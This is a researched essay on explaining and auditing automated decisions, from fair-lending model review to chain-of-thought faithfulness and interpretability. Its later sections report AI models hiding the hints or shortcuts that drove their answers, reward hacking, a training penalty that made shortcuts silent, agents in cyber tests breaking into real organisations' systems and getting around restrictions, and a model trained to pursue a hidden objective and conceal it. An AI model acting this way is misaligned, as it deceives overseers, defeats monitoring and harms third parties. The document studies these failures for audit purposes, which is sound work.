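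1. The team rates the model's risk. A model that decides who gets credit, or at what price, receives more scrutiny than one with less effect on customers.
2. Reviewers check the inputs for protected characteristics and close substitutes for them. Some lenders keep green, yellow and red lists of variables.
3. For high-risk models, the team compares outcomes between groups, using the adverse impact ratio or similar measures.
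4. If it finds a disparity, it looks for a less discriminatory model that performs about as well.
5. If the lender still wants to use a model that produces a disparity, staff often write a memo justifying this to the regulator.

One participant said the memo covers the model's variables, its performance, the test results and any workable alternatives, with the lender's reasons for adopting or rejecting them. The memo justifies the model as a whole. None of the five steps requires anyone to find out why the model refused a particular person.

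Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally do not have applicants' race on file. Many estimate it from surnames and addresses, a method that spread after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) indicated it was acceptable. Lenders have no comparable method for most other protected characteristics. One engineer said firms tested mainly for race and sex discrimination and had little interest in going further, because regulators were satisfied with that.

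Participants said that examinations drove this work far more than lawsuits did. A bank expects examiners whether or not anyone has complained, so it has a reason to test a model before using it. In employment, the federal anti-discrimination agency acts almost entirely on complaints, so a rejected applicant first has to suspect discrimination.

### How much accuracy a fairer model may cost

Suppose the lender's staff find an alternative model that approves 58% of white applicants and 49% of Black applicants. The ratio of Black to white approval rates rises to 0.84, but the alternative is one percentage point less accurate than the original model. US law does not specify whether that is close enough to the original's accuracy.

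*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) identifies three common thresholds. Some institutions accept an alternative whose performance is within one or two percentage points of the original's. Others accept one that falls within the original's margin of statistical error, or one that at least beats the system they used before. The alternative here would pass the first test, but some lenders in Black and colleagues' study accepted no loss of performance. One participant recalled modellers arguing that a change of 0.000001 in a standard performance measure was meaningful.

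Another participant pointed out that lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or even 5% before retraining it. A lender that tolerates this will struggle to argue that it cannot accept a smaller decline to reduce a disparity.

The result also depends on how thoroughly the lender searches for a fairer model. Most participants described removing one input at a time and retraining the model. When a model has hundreds of overlapping inputs, the remaining ones can often supply the same information, and several participants considered the method outdated. A few lenders instead built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed well enough.

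Even when a search finds a better model, the fair-lending team only advises, and an executive can keep the original model and accept the legal risk. One former regulator saw a large difference between lenders that wanted to find a better model and those that wanted to show they had looked for one.

Some lenders also hide the test results from the people who build the models, for fear that using information about race would itself count as disparate treatment. One engineer described modellers who were told to change a model but could not see the analysis that showed what was wrong, even though they could have acted on an explanation immediately. Another lender gave its modellers a tool that estimated bias, but limited how often they could run it so that they could not infer demographic information from the results.

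### Examiners build their own models

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of credit card lenders that used complex scoring models. Examiners first compared outcomes and found that Black and Hispanic applicants fared disproportionately badly in approvals and pricing, then established that certain scoring models contributed to the disparities.

Next, they used open-source software to build alternatives with the same type of machine-learning algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well. They told the lenders to search for less discriminatory models themselves, and to document the business need each model served and why they chose the one they used.

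A lender can claim in its memo that no better model was available. The examiners could challenge that claim by building a better one, without having to find a weakness in the lender's account of how its own model worked.

Examiners looked at car-loan companies, some of whose models used more than a thousand variables, and found that these lenders had not checked whether their method of choosing the reasons in refusal letters produced accurate results. The examiners told them to test it. They based their own findings about discrimination on outcomes, inputs and alternative models.

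The lenders began setting up search procedures and revising their policies. The CFPB did not name the lenders or report that any had replaced a model or reconsidered a refusal. In Bovens's terms, the lenders answered to a forum that could question them, judge them and demand changes, but the applicants had no way of knowing this. Black and colleagues note that confidentiality can make lenders more candid with examiners, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well the system works.

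### The CFPB abandons disparate impact

Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the CFPB finalised a rule ending its use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule took effect on 21 July. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already dropped disparate impact from its examinations and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August.

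The bureau now says the Act does not cover disparate impact. NCLC notes that the regulation had recognised it since 1977, and Black and colleagues add that courts have consistently read the Act to cover it. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued to overturn the change on 29 October 2026. It was the second lawsuit against the rule.

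States may fill part of the gap. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). But lenders are resisting there too, and the mortgage lenders' association is suing to stop New Jersey's rules (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*).

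Under the new federal rule, a ratio of 0.70 no longer gives the CFPB grounds to demand a better model. An examiner looking for intent might find an incriminating email or a prohibited input, but a complex model can disadvantage a group through combinations of ordinary inputs even when neither exists. To show that the lender intended this, the examiner would first have to know how the model treats people, and she might rely more on the lender's own explanation.

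### What outside auditors lack

Independent researchers and commercial auditors seldom have an examiner's legal powers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit inputs and observe outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information |
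| White-box | Inspect everything inside the model and retrain it |
| Outside-the-box | See training data, code, documentation, internal tests and details of how the organisation uses the system |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which most outside audits of leading AI systems had relied on, is not enough. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs and can easily miss rare failures. She cannot tell whether an output came from the model or from a filter around it. A developer who knows her tests can also change how the system behaves on them without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues accept that wider access could lead to leaks of secrets, and suggest letting auditors work at secure sites or run analyses without being able to copy the model.

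*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access. The results of black-box tests come from the system itself, and the same test works on any type of model. Black-box access could be necessary for every audit and still not be sufficient, so the two positions are compatible.

The access an auditor needs depends on what she wants to establish. She can calculate the 0.70 ratio from past decisions without querying the model. She needs to query it to find out whether changing only an applicant's recorded sex changes the decision. She also needs suitable data and details of how the lender built its model if she wants to train a fairer alternative, as the CFPB's examiners did. *Mechanistic explanation* requires access to the model's internals, but without the training data and documentation it would not show whether the lender had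 passed over a fairer model.

Outside auditors' access had improved little by 2026, at least for the most advanced general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that auditors can often only query a model, and that their access still depends on the developer's discretion. Developers sometimes update a model halfway through an evaluation, which invalidates earlier results, or limit queries so strictly that testing becomes very slow. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators typically get too little time and technical information.

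Auditors also need independence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites earlier research on audits that developers called external, even though they chose and paid the auditor, set the scope and could sometimes block negative results. An auditor with complete access but no right to publish may be of little use to anyone outside the company.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues that independence also requires being able to repeat tests and keep evaluating over time. The study examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams who designed their own tests, but did not control the computing power, funding or model access they needed, were at most partly independent. The analysis relies on public documents, so it may miss informal influence. But it shows why an auditor should ask who can withdraw her access, as well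 as what she can currently see.

### Why attribution methods disagree

An auditor with limited access may ask the lender to explain its decisions. Even if the lender answers honestly, its explanation depends on which explanation method it uses.

In another example, a bank's model deducts 20 points if an applicant has both a short job history and a missed payment, but nothing if she has only one. It also deducts 12 points for high debt. An applicant with all three loses 32 points, and the bank refuses her. The table shows how many of those points four calculations attribute to each factor.

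| Calculation | Short job history | Missed payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one factor at a time | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| SHAP, compared with someone who has none of the three | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| LIME-style fit to cases where each factor is present half the time | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| LIME-style fit to cases where each factor is present 90% of the time | 18 | 18 | 12 |

Removing either the short job history or the missed payment removes the whole 20-point deduction, so the first method assigns 20 points to each. SHAP assigns 10 to each because neither factor alone would lead to a deduction. LIME's result depends on which cases count as similar to the applicant's. The more similar those cases are, the more of them have both factors, and the more points LIME assigns to each factor.

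Debt is the most important reason in two rows and the least important in the other two, although the model, the applicant and the refusal are the same in all four. The calculations are all correct. The first calculation measures what would happen if one factor were removed, while SHAP divides a total among the factors. An auditor who asks for the "main reason" could mean either.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates SHAP well above LIME for faithfulness and stability. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, based on earlier studies. They also note that SHAP depends on the comparison group and on assumptions about how the inputs are related.

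### When the lender chooses the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this ambiguity matters most when the two sides have opposing interests. An engineer fixing her own model can try several explanation methods and keep whichever helps, but a lender under investigation may prefer the one that makes it look best.

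In the example, an auditor may worry about job history because women are more likely to have taken career breaks. If the lender uses SHAP, it can truthfully report that debt was the largest factor. Bordt and colleagues conclude that after-the-fact explanations cannot achieve the transparency the law seeks in such disputes, because there is no agreed correct explanation to compare with the one the lender chose.

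*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reviews earlier studies showing that companies can also deliberately make an unfair model's explanations look innocent. The paper itself argues that after-the-fact methods can never certify that a model reasons fairly. By its definition of fair explanation, a model is procedurally biased if people from different groups who are alike in every way relevant to the task get systematically different explanations, even if they all get the loan. But which characteristics are relevant depends on assumptions about cause and effect that an explanation method cannot supply.

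A regulator could fix the method, its settings and the comparison group in advance, so that the lender could not choose them after seeing the results. US credit rules, by contrast, let lenders choose among comparisons. Even with a prescribed method, a lender could design its model with that method in mind, so the regulator would also need other tests.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, proposes avoiding the problem by writing down the reasoning structure before the system makes decisions. A language model would extract facts from an application, and a Bayesian network, an explicit map of how variables affect one another's probabilities, would do the reasoning. An auditor could then examine the same structure that produced the decision. Leonelli acknowledges that reliably translating documents into the network's variables is still an unsolved problem.

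### Fewer queries, if the explanation is true

Explanations can still greatly reduce the number of queries an audit needs. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether a model is sensitive to a particular input. For a linear rule, one suitable counterfactual can be enough.

Return to the bank that subtracts 10 points per missed payment from income in thousands of euros. Suppose an auditor knows that the rule is linear but not what the weights are, and suspects that the bank also uses age. She asks about the applicant who earns 36,000 euros, has two missed payments and is 14 points short of approval. If the bank measures distance in a straight line, the nearest approved point changes each input in proportion to its weight:

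- Income, in thousands: 36 + 14 × 1 / (1² + 10²) ≈ 36.14
- Missed payments: 2 − 14 × 10 / (1² + 10²) ≈ 0.61
- Age: no change

In the counterfactual, missed payments change ten times as much as income, so their weight is ten times as large. Age does not change, so its weight is zero. The applicant cannot act on advice to have 0.61 missed payments, but the auditor has learned how the rule treats all three inputs. Without the counterfactual, she would need many queries to find the boundary between approval and refusal, and more for each additional input.

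With other models and other kinds of explanation, the number of queries the auditor needs falls by less. Yadav and colleagues found that explanations in the form of rules or paths through a decision tree may help little in the worst case, though they help considerably on average. If the bank's explanation omits a change in age that it should include, the auditor will draw the wrong conclusion from her single query.

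An examiner can catch some false explanations by comparing them. *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2020) compares an online service to a nightclub bouncer who invents a reason for turning someone away. One guest cannot tell whether the reason is true, but someone who collects many answers may find two that contradict each other. For example, a lender might blame a refusal solely on debt but approve an otherwise identical applicant with the same debt. Finding such a pair may take many queries, which offsets some of the work saved by relying on explanations.

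### Proof that the explanation came from the model

Cryptography offers another check. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) adapted LIME for use with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret data it uses.

The bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes its model without disclosing it. When it decides on an application, it supplies the decision, the explanation and a proof. Anyone with the proof can check that the committed model produced the decision and that the bank calculated the explanation by the agreed procedure.

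In the Dun & Bradstreet case, a suitable proof would have let CK check that the explanation came from the calculation used to refuse her, without revealing the formula. But companies would have to adopt the system before a dispute arose, and a court or regulator would probably have to make them.

A valid proof does not establish that LIME describes the model well. In the example with three factors, the bank could prove either LIME result, the one that ranks debt as the largest factor or the one that ranks it as the smallest. The parties would have to agree on LIME's settings beforehand, and the agreed settings could still produce a poor approximation of the model.

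The proof also doesn't cover the facts that went into the model, so it would be just as valid for a refusal based on someone else's missed payments. The bank can prove that all its explanations are genuine while approving 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. To discover that gap, an auditor still has to obtain the decisions and compare the groups, and to change it she needs a law that holds the bank responsible for it.

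## Language models asked to explain themselves

A lender needs a separate method such as SHAP or LIME to explain a scoring model's output, but a language model can write its own explanation. If a bank asks the model why it refused an applicant, it will produce a paragraph about her income and payment history within seconds, in words a loan officer could read out over the phone.

People who imagined being accused of illegal renting wanted a short account of their own case instead of numbers, and bank staff needed an explanation they could pass on to customers. A language model can explain its decision to either group and answer follow-up questions, at almost no cost. But the reasons it gives may be neither the cause of the decision nor a justification for it, even when they sound like both. If a model explains a loan refusal by writing "She has missed two payments, which suggests a higher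 risk of default", something else in the file may have changed its answer, and the bank may never have checked whether missed payments predict default among its customers.

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The answer often contains a shorter explanation. The chain of thought can influence the decision because it comes first, unlike an explanation written afterward.

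V asked language models to explain rule-based refusals. He could calculate the true reasons from the rules, which let him show that a person given a true reason may still be refused. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for a language model's own decisions, so researchers have to test its explanations indirectly.

### Planting a cue

The usual test adds something to the question that changes the model's answer, then checks whether the written reasoning mentions it. For a bank that uses a language model to assess loans, it could work like this:

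1. A researcher submits an application, and the model approves it.
2. She submits the same application with one extra line: "The branch manager thinks we should refuse this one." The model refuses it.
3. She repeats both versions several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question by chance.
4. She reads the reasoning behind the refusals. If it discusses only missed payments, it leaves out what changed the decision.

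The researcher can run the test without looking inside the model, but it covers only the influences she thinks to vary. Reasoning that mentions the manager could still be wrong about everything else.

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran this kind of test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It asked multiple-choice questions and added hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen a particular answer. Another hint told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, and then gave an answer. When the models used a hint, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

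Reasoning that omitted the hints was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned them, so the models were not leaving them out to save space. When Anthropic trained Claude to make better use of its reasoning on hard mathematics and coding problems, Claude mentioned the hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for picking wrong answers that the hints pointed to. Developers call this "reward hacking", or earning the reward without doing the task properly. The models learned to follow the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Anthropic gives the example of a question about which of four things increases cancer risk, with a hint that points to fish. The model writes a long argument for fish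 without mentioning the hint, so a reader would be misinformed about fish and wouldn't learn why the model chose it.

These quizzes used artificial hints, and the models could answer the questions without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic accepts that a model might be less able to omit its real reasons on a task it can solve only by working through the steps in writing.

### What newer models write, and what users see

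Researchers have since tested many newer models, and some now measure the reasoning and the answer separately. *Lie to Me* (2026) found the largest differences in three models that anyone can download:

| Model | Reasoning that mentions the hint | Answers that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

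*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives overall figures of 87.5% for reasoning and 28.6% for answers.

The figures for reasoning are much higher than Anthropic's from 2025, but part of the increase may come from the scoring. These percentages are based on keyword counts, and a model can write "the user thinks it's A" and then argue for A without saying that the user's opinion determined its answer. *Lie to Me* also scored faithfulness in two ways, getting 69.7% with a language model as judge and 82.6% with a method based partly on matching text patterns. The two scores differed most for hints in which the user suggested an answer or the model had apparently given one before. The gap between reasoning and answers is harder to attribute to scoring, because the same keyword search was used for both.

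A refused loan applicant would normally see only the model's answer, which is less likely than its reasoning to mention what changed the decision. An auditor who could demand the reasoning would learn more, but the bank might not have it, since several of the newest commercial models show business customers like the bank only a summary.

A bank that sends a customer such an answer as the reason it refused her is presenting it as the cause of the decision, even if a developer could defend the answer as only a justification.

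*Lie to Me* also found that models in every family were less faithful about hints that applied social pressure than about hints that involved breaking rules. A branch manager's opinion is a form of social pressure, and loan files probably contain such opinions more often than stolen answers.

Other tests examine whether the reasoning affects the answer at all, by cutting the reasoning short or removing steps and checking whether the answer changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning and observes whether the model follows them. If a researcher changes "two missed payments" to "no missed payments" halfway through, and the model still refuses the loan because of missed payments, the written reasoning probably did not cause the refusal. The study concludes that how much the reasoning affects the answer depends on the difficulty of the task. For example,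 a model has little need for written reasoning to subtract 20 from 36 if it can do so without writing anything down.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. After the researchers removed statements about what each answer was based on, the remaining reasoning was 96% as similar as in pairs where the answers agreed. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed significantly along with its answer. A bank's model might write almost the same analysis for an approval and a refusal, changing only the sentence that names the deciding factor. An applicant who saw only the refusal couldn't tell, but an auditor could compare the two analyses.

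### Google's penalty for shortcuts

A model's written reasoning often omits what matters, but an accident at Google suggests that training a model to write better explanations can backfire. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

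*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often terms related to hacking appeared in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

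If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the reasoning mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Someone who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would have thought the problem was more than half solved, although it had grown.

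Shortcuts scored badly when the model described them but could score well when it didn't, so training made silent shortcuts more common. This could happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change, though the affected run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released.

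Suppose a bank's reviewers mark down every explanation that mentions an applicant's street, because customers find this offensive and regulators may object. The bank's model could learn to leave the street out of its explanations while still using it to decide. Complaints would fall, but an auditor would lose the clearest sign that the model was using the street. Rewarding explanations that customers find convincing carries a similar risk, because customers cannot tell whether an explanation is true.

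Training on explanations can be safer if the developer first finds out what changed the decision. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without a cue, then rewrites the reasoning so that it correctly states whether the cue changed the answer. A bank could check whether an applicant's street affected a decision in the same way, by changing the address and rerunning the application. But the bank would have to think of testing the street, and the model's explanations might still omit influences that nobody had tested.

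A forum that relies on a model's written reasoning also needs to know how easily the model can control that reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over its chain of thought, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark that measures such control did not yet exist.

### When an agent causes damage

Some language models work as agents that run commands, visit websites and fill in forms. When an agent causes damage, the people affected want to ask it why. Its reply is new text, written afterwards from whatever record of the session it can still read. At least one agent has falsely denied something it did, so investigators also need the log of an agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote at the time.

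On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which different Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

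Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude's code then reached a security company that automatically installs software packages to scan them for malware. The code copied login credentials and gained access to more of the company's systems. In another test, a model that could not reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

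If asked why they had attacked real companies, these models could not have identified the configuration error from the information they had in the test. Investigators would have to ask the people who set up the tests, including those at the outside partner that built them, how the error happened. Even a perfectly faithful account of a model's reasoning would leave that out.

The models' own text was still useful. During part of its run, the model that scanned 9,000 targets recognised that it was in a cloud account "with no connection to the capture-the-flag challenge", the exercise it was meant to complete, and stopped its attack there. The record of its actions matches what it wrote. The passage also shows that a model could sometimes tell from its surroundings that it had left the exercise, which weakens a possible excuse for the incidents.

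Anthropic's first account was incomplete. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported that the earliest incidents dated from April. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, it discovered some that the search had missed, including a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found no further incidents of similar or greater severity.

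The first stage did not depend on how the models described their behaviour, so it could flag an attack that they never mentioned in their reasoning. The second stage relied on one Claude model to judge the work of others, so an outside investigator has good reason to check a sample by hand.

METR can do this because its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. It gives METR a record to examine and people to question. An agent's explanation cannot replace either. But METR has this access because Anthropic agreed, whereas a bank examiner can demand it.

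Such incidents can also happen without a configuration error. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute ran the test and published the first report, so the public did not have to wait for the developer to disclose its own model's failure.

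### What an affected authority needs to know

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers less serious cases. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders cannot compare its descriptions with the websites' records.

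Suppose an AI agent submits a false report through a public authority's website. The authority cannot discard the report or check whether anyone has acted on it until it knows the report is false, so no explanation from the agent can make up for late notice. The authority needs the text and time of the submission to find the report. It also needs someone at the developer with the power to prevent another false report by changing how the company runs its tests. The agent's reasoning might help that person find out why the agent submitted the report, but the agent cannot answer to the authority for a late warning.

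### Using written reasoning as evidence

Written reasoning often reveals what a model is doing. In March 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* described an advanced model that was supposed to fix a small codebase. Its chain of thought showed that it was reward hacking, and this happened in a real training run rather than a test with planted hints. The researchers thought reading the chain of thought was a promising way to monitor models, because people cannot check everything an agent does as its tasks get longer and more complex. Even at the end of Google's accidental experiment, the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts in its reasoning.

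A factor's presence in a model's stated reasoning is much stronger evidence than its absence. If the reasoning behind a refusal refers to the branch manager's opinion, an auditor knows what to test next, but the manager may have influenced the decision even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

Written reasoning is more useful to auditors, who can read many files, than to affected people, who may see only their own. Suppose a manager's notes changed 20 decisions, and the model's reasoning mentions such a note 25% of the time, the rate at which Claude's reasoning mentioned hints in 2025. If the cases are independent, an auditor who reads all 20 files has a 99.7% chance of finding at least one mention. An applicant who can read only her own file has a 25% chance. If training lowers the rate to 2%, the auditor's chance falls to 33%. Training a model to write more presentable reasoning can therefore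 weaken even an audit of many cases.

Investigators can check some statements in the reasoning against logs. If a model writes that it looked up an applicant's credit record, the log should show a request for that record. Investigators cannot confirm from logs that two missed payments were the deciding factor, but the bank can test this by changing the input to show those payments as made and running the application again. To allow such tests, the bank has to store the full input and the version of the model that made the decision, as well as the reasoning. An auditor could then remove the manager's note and rerun the application several times. If the model consistently approves it, the applicant has evidence that the note led to her rejection, even if the model's explanation never mentioned it.

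## Mechanistic explanation: three experiments inside language models

An auditor who reruns a loan application without the branch manager's note can learn whether the note changed the decision, but only if she thinks to test it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such influences in the model's computation. This is difficult because a language model performs billions of calculations for each word it writes, and the resulting numbers aren't labeled with what they represent.

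### From numbers to a graph

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test those proposals.

A language model's neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, by building a "replacement model" that imitates much of its computation using parts that are easier to interpret, called features. The replacement model had 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label each feature by reading the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas.

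They then link the features in a graph. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A direct link also ran from Dallas to Austin.

The graph describes the replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Claude itself and activated those for California. Claude's output was then "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Claude computes the state on its way to the answer, rather than relying only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

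### How Claude adds 36 and 59

When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude calculates 36 + 59, they found two paths running in parallel:

- **Size:** features that respond to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 lead to a sum near 92.
- **Last digit:** a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a sum ending in 5.

Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, and Claude answers 95.

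The researchers then asked Claude how it got the answer. Claude wrote that it added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer in this conversation too, and found the same features as before. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition by a separate process.

The last-digit feature also helps Claude add numbers when the text contains no explicit sum. In a list of citations, it helped Claude predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

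Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 misdescribes what it did, but it is a good justification, because anyone can follow the steps and confirm that the answer is 95. The true account, "near 92 and ending in 5", is convincing only to someone who already trusts the estimate. The false explanation is therefore more useful to a caseworker deciding whether to rely on the sum, and to the person whose benefit depends on it.

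An auditor might need the true account. If a model answered 85, someone who believed the schoolbook account would conclude that it had failed to carry the 1. But a rough estimate of 88, combined with a last digit of 5, would also give 85, and the developer would have a different fault to fix. The auditor could not tell from the wrong answer alone which fault had caused it.

### A search for a hidden objective

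Developers often train language models with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. In 2025 Anthropic deliberately gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, then had four teams of people investigate it.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes how the training worked. The model first read invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Anthropic then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit biases that Anthropic had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general aim as well as specific habits.

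Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that several teams found the problem and that some of them used interpretability tools productively.

Researchers could also get hints without examining the model's internals. The model had been trained not to reveal the biases when it answered as an assistant, but it did so more often when writing in other voices. It revealed something about them in 1.2% of samples when researchers had it write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when they had it continue a third-person description of the assistant.

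Sheshadri and colleagues built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and trained it to resist interrogation. Both methods failed almost completely on this model. One internal feature was still active when the model exploited a bias, for instance by writing that July has "31.0 days". But the feature also responded to chemistry terms, and the researchers were unsure whether finding it would have led an audit team to the objective.

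Lindsey and colleagues traced Anthropic's original model. They found a feature for reward-model biases that was active in all 100 short chats they tried, whatever the subject. When they removed the chat format and left only the text, it was active in one of the 100. They then suppressed this feature and several related ones:

| Behaviour | Before | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem it has just written | about 48% | about 12% |
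| Mentioning emergency calls after a question about law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the user to vote after the same question | 56% | 0% |

The bias features mattered less when the model was asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. Its answer, "chocolate", came mainly from a separate tendency to name chocolate whenever recipes came up. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

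This would help an auditor a great deal, because she could not trust the model's denials and now has a cause she can switch off to see what changes. A user who asked about law schools and received advice on calling the police could also understand the finding that "the model adds things that it expects to score well", but would have to take the experts' word for it. The researchers also knew which objective they were looking for, which an auditor of an ordinary model would not.

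Anthropic gave the same task to AI agents so that the search could be repeated many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when many agents pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key. The training data contained the invented documents, so a good search could lead almost straight to the answer without any understanding of the model's internals.

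In a broader test, the best tools needed no access to a model's internals. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours of 14 kinds. An agent that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour about 37% of the time. The best tools, in which another model wrote a wide range of prompts, raised this above 50%. Internal tools had mixed results, although one raised success from 0% to 88% on a group of models that secretly opposed AI regulation. Agents also failed to use good evidence. Some tried a helpful tool a few times and went back to chatting, and others saw the hidden behaviour but mistook it for a quirk.

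*How to train your model organism* (2026) found that the more readily a model stated its planted bias, the more often an auditing agent without internal access detected it (a correlation of 0.79). Auditors therefore have the best reason to ask for internal access when a model never mentions what drives its behavior, as in the next experiment.

### Race and sex in résumé screening

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models decide which job applicants to interview. They used real résumés from the IT sector and changed the names so that the same résumé seemed to come from a Black or white applicant, or from a man or a woman. They also used four wordings to tell the models not to discriminate.

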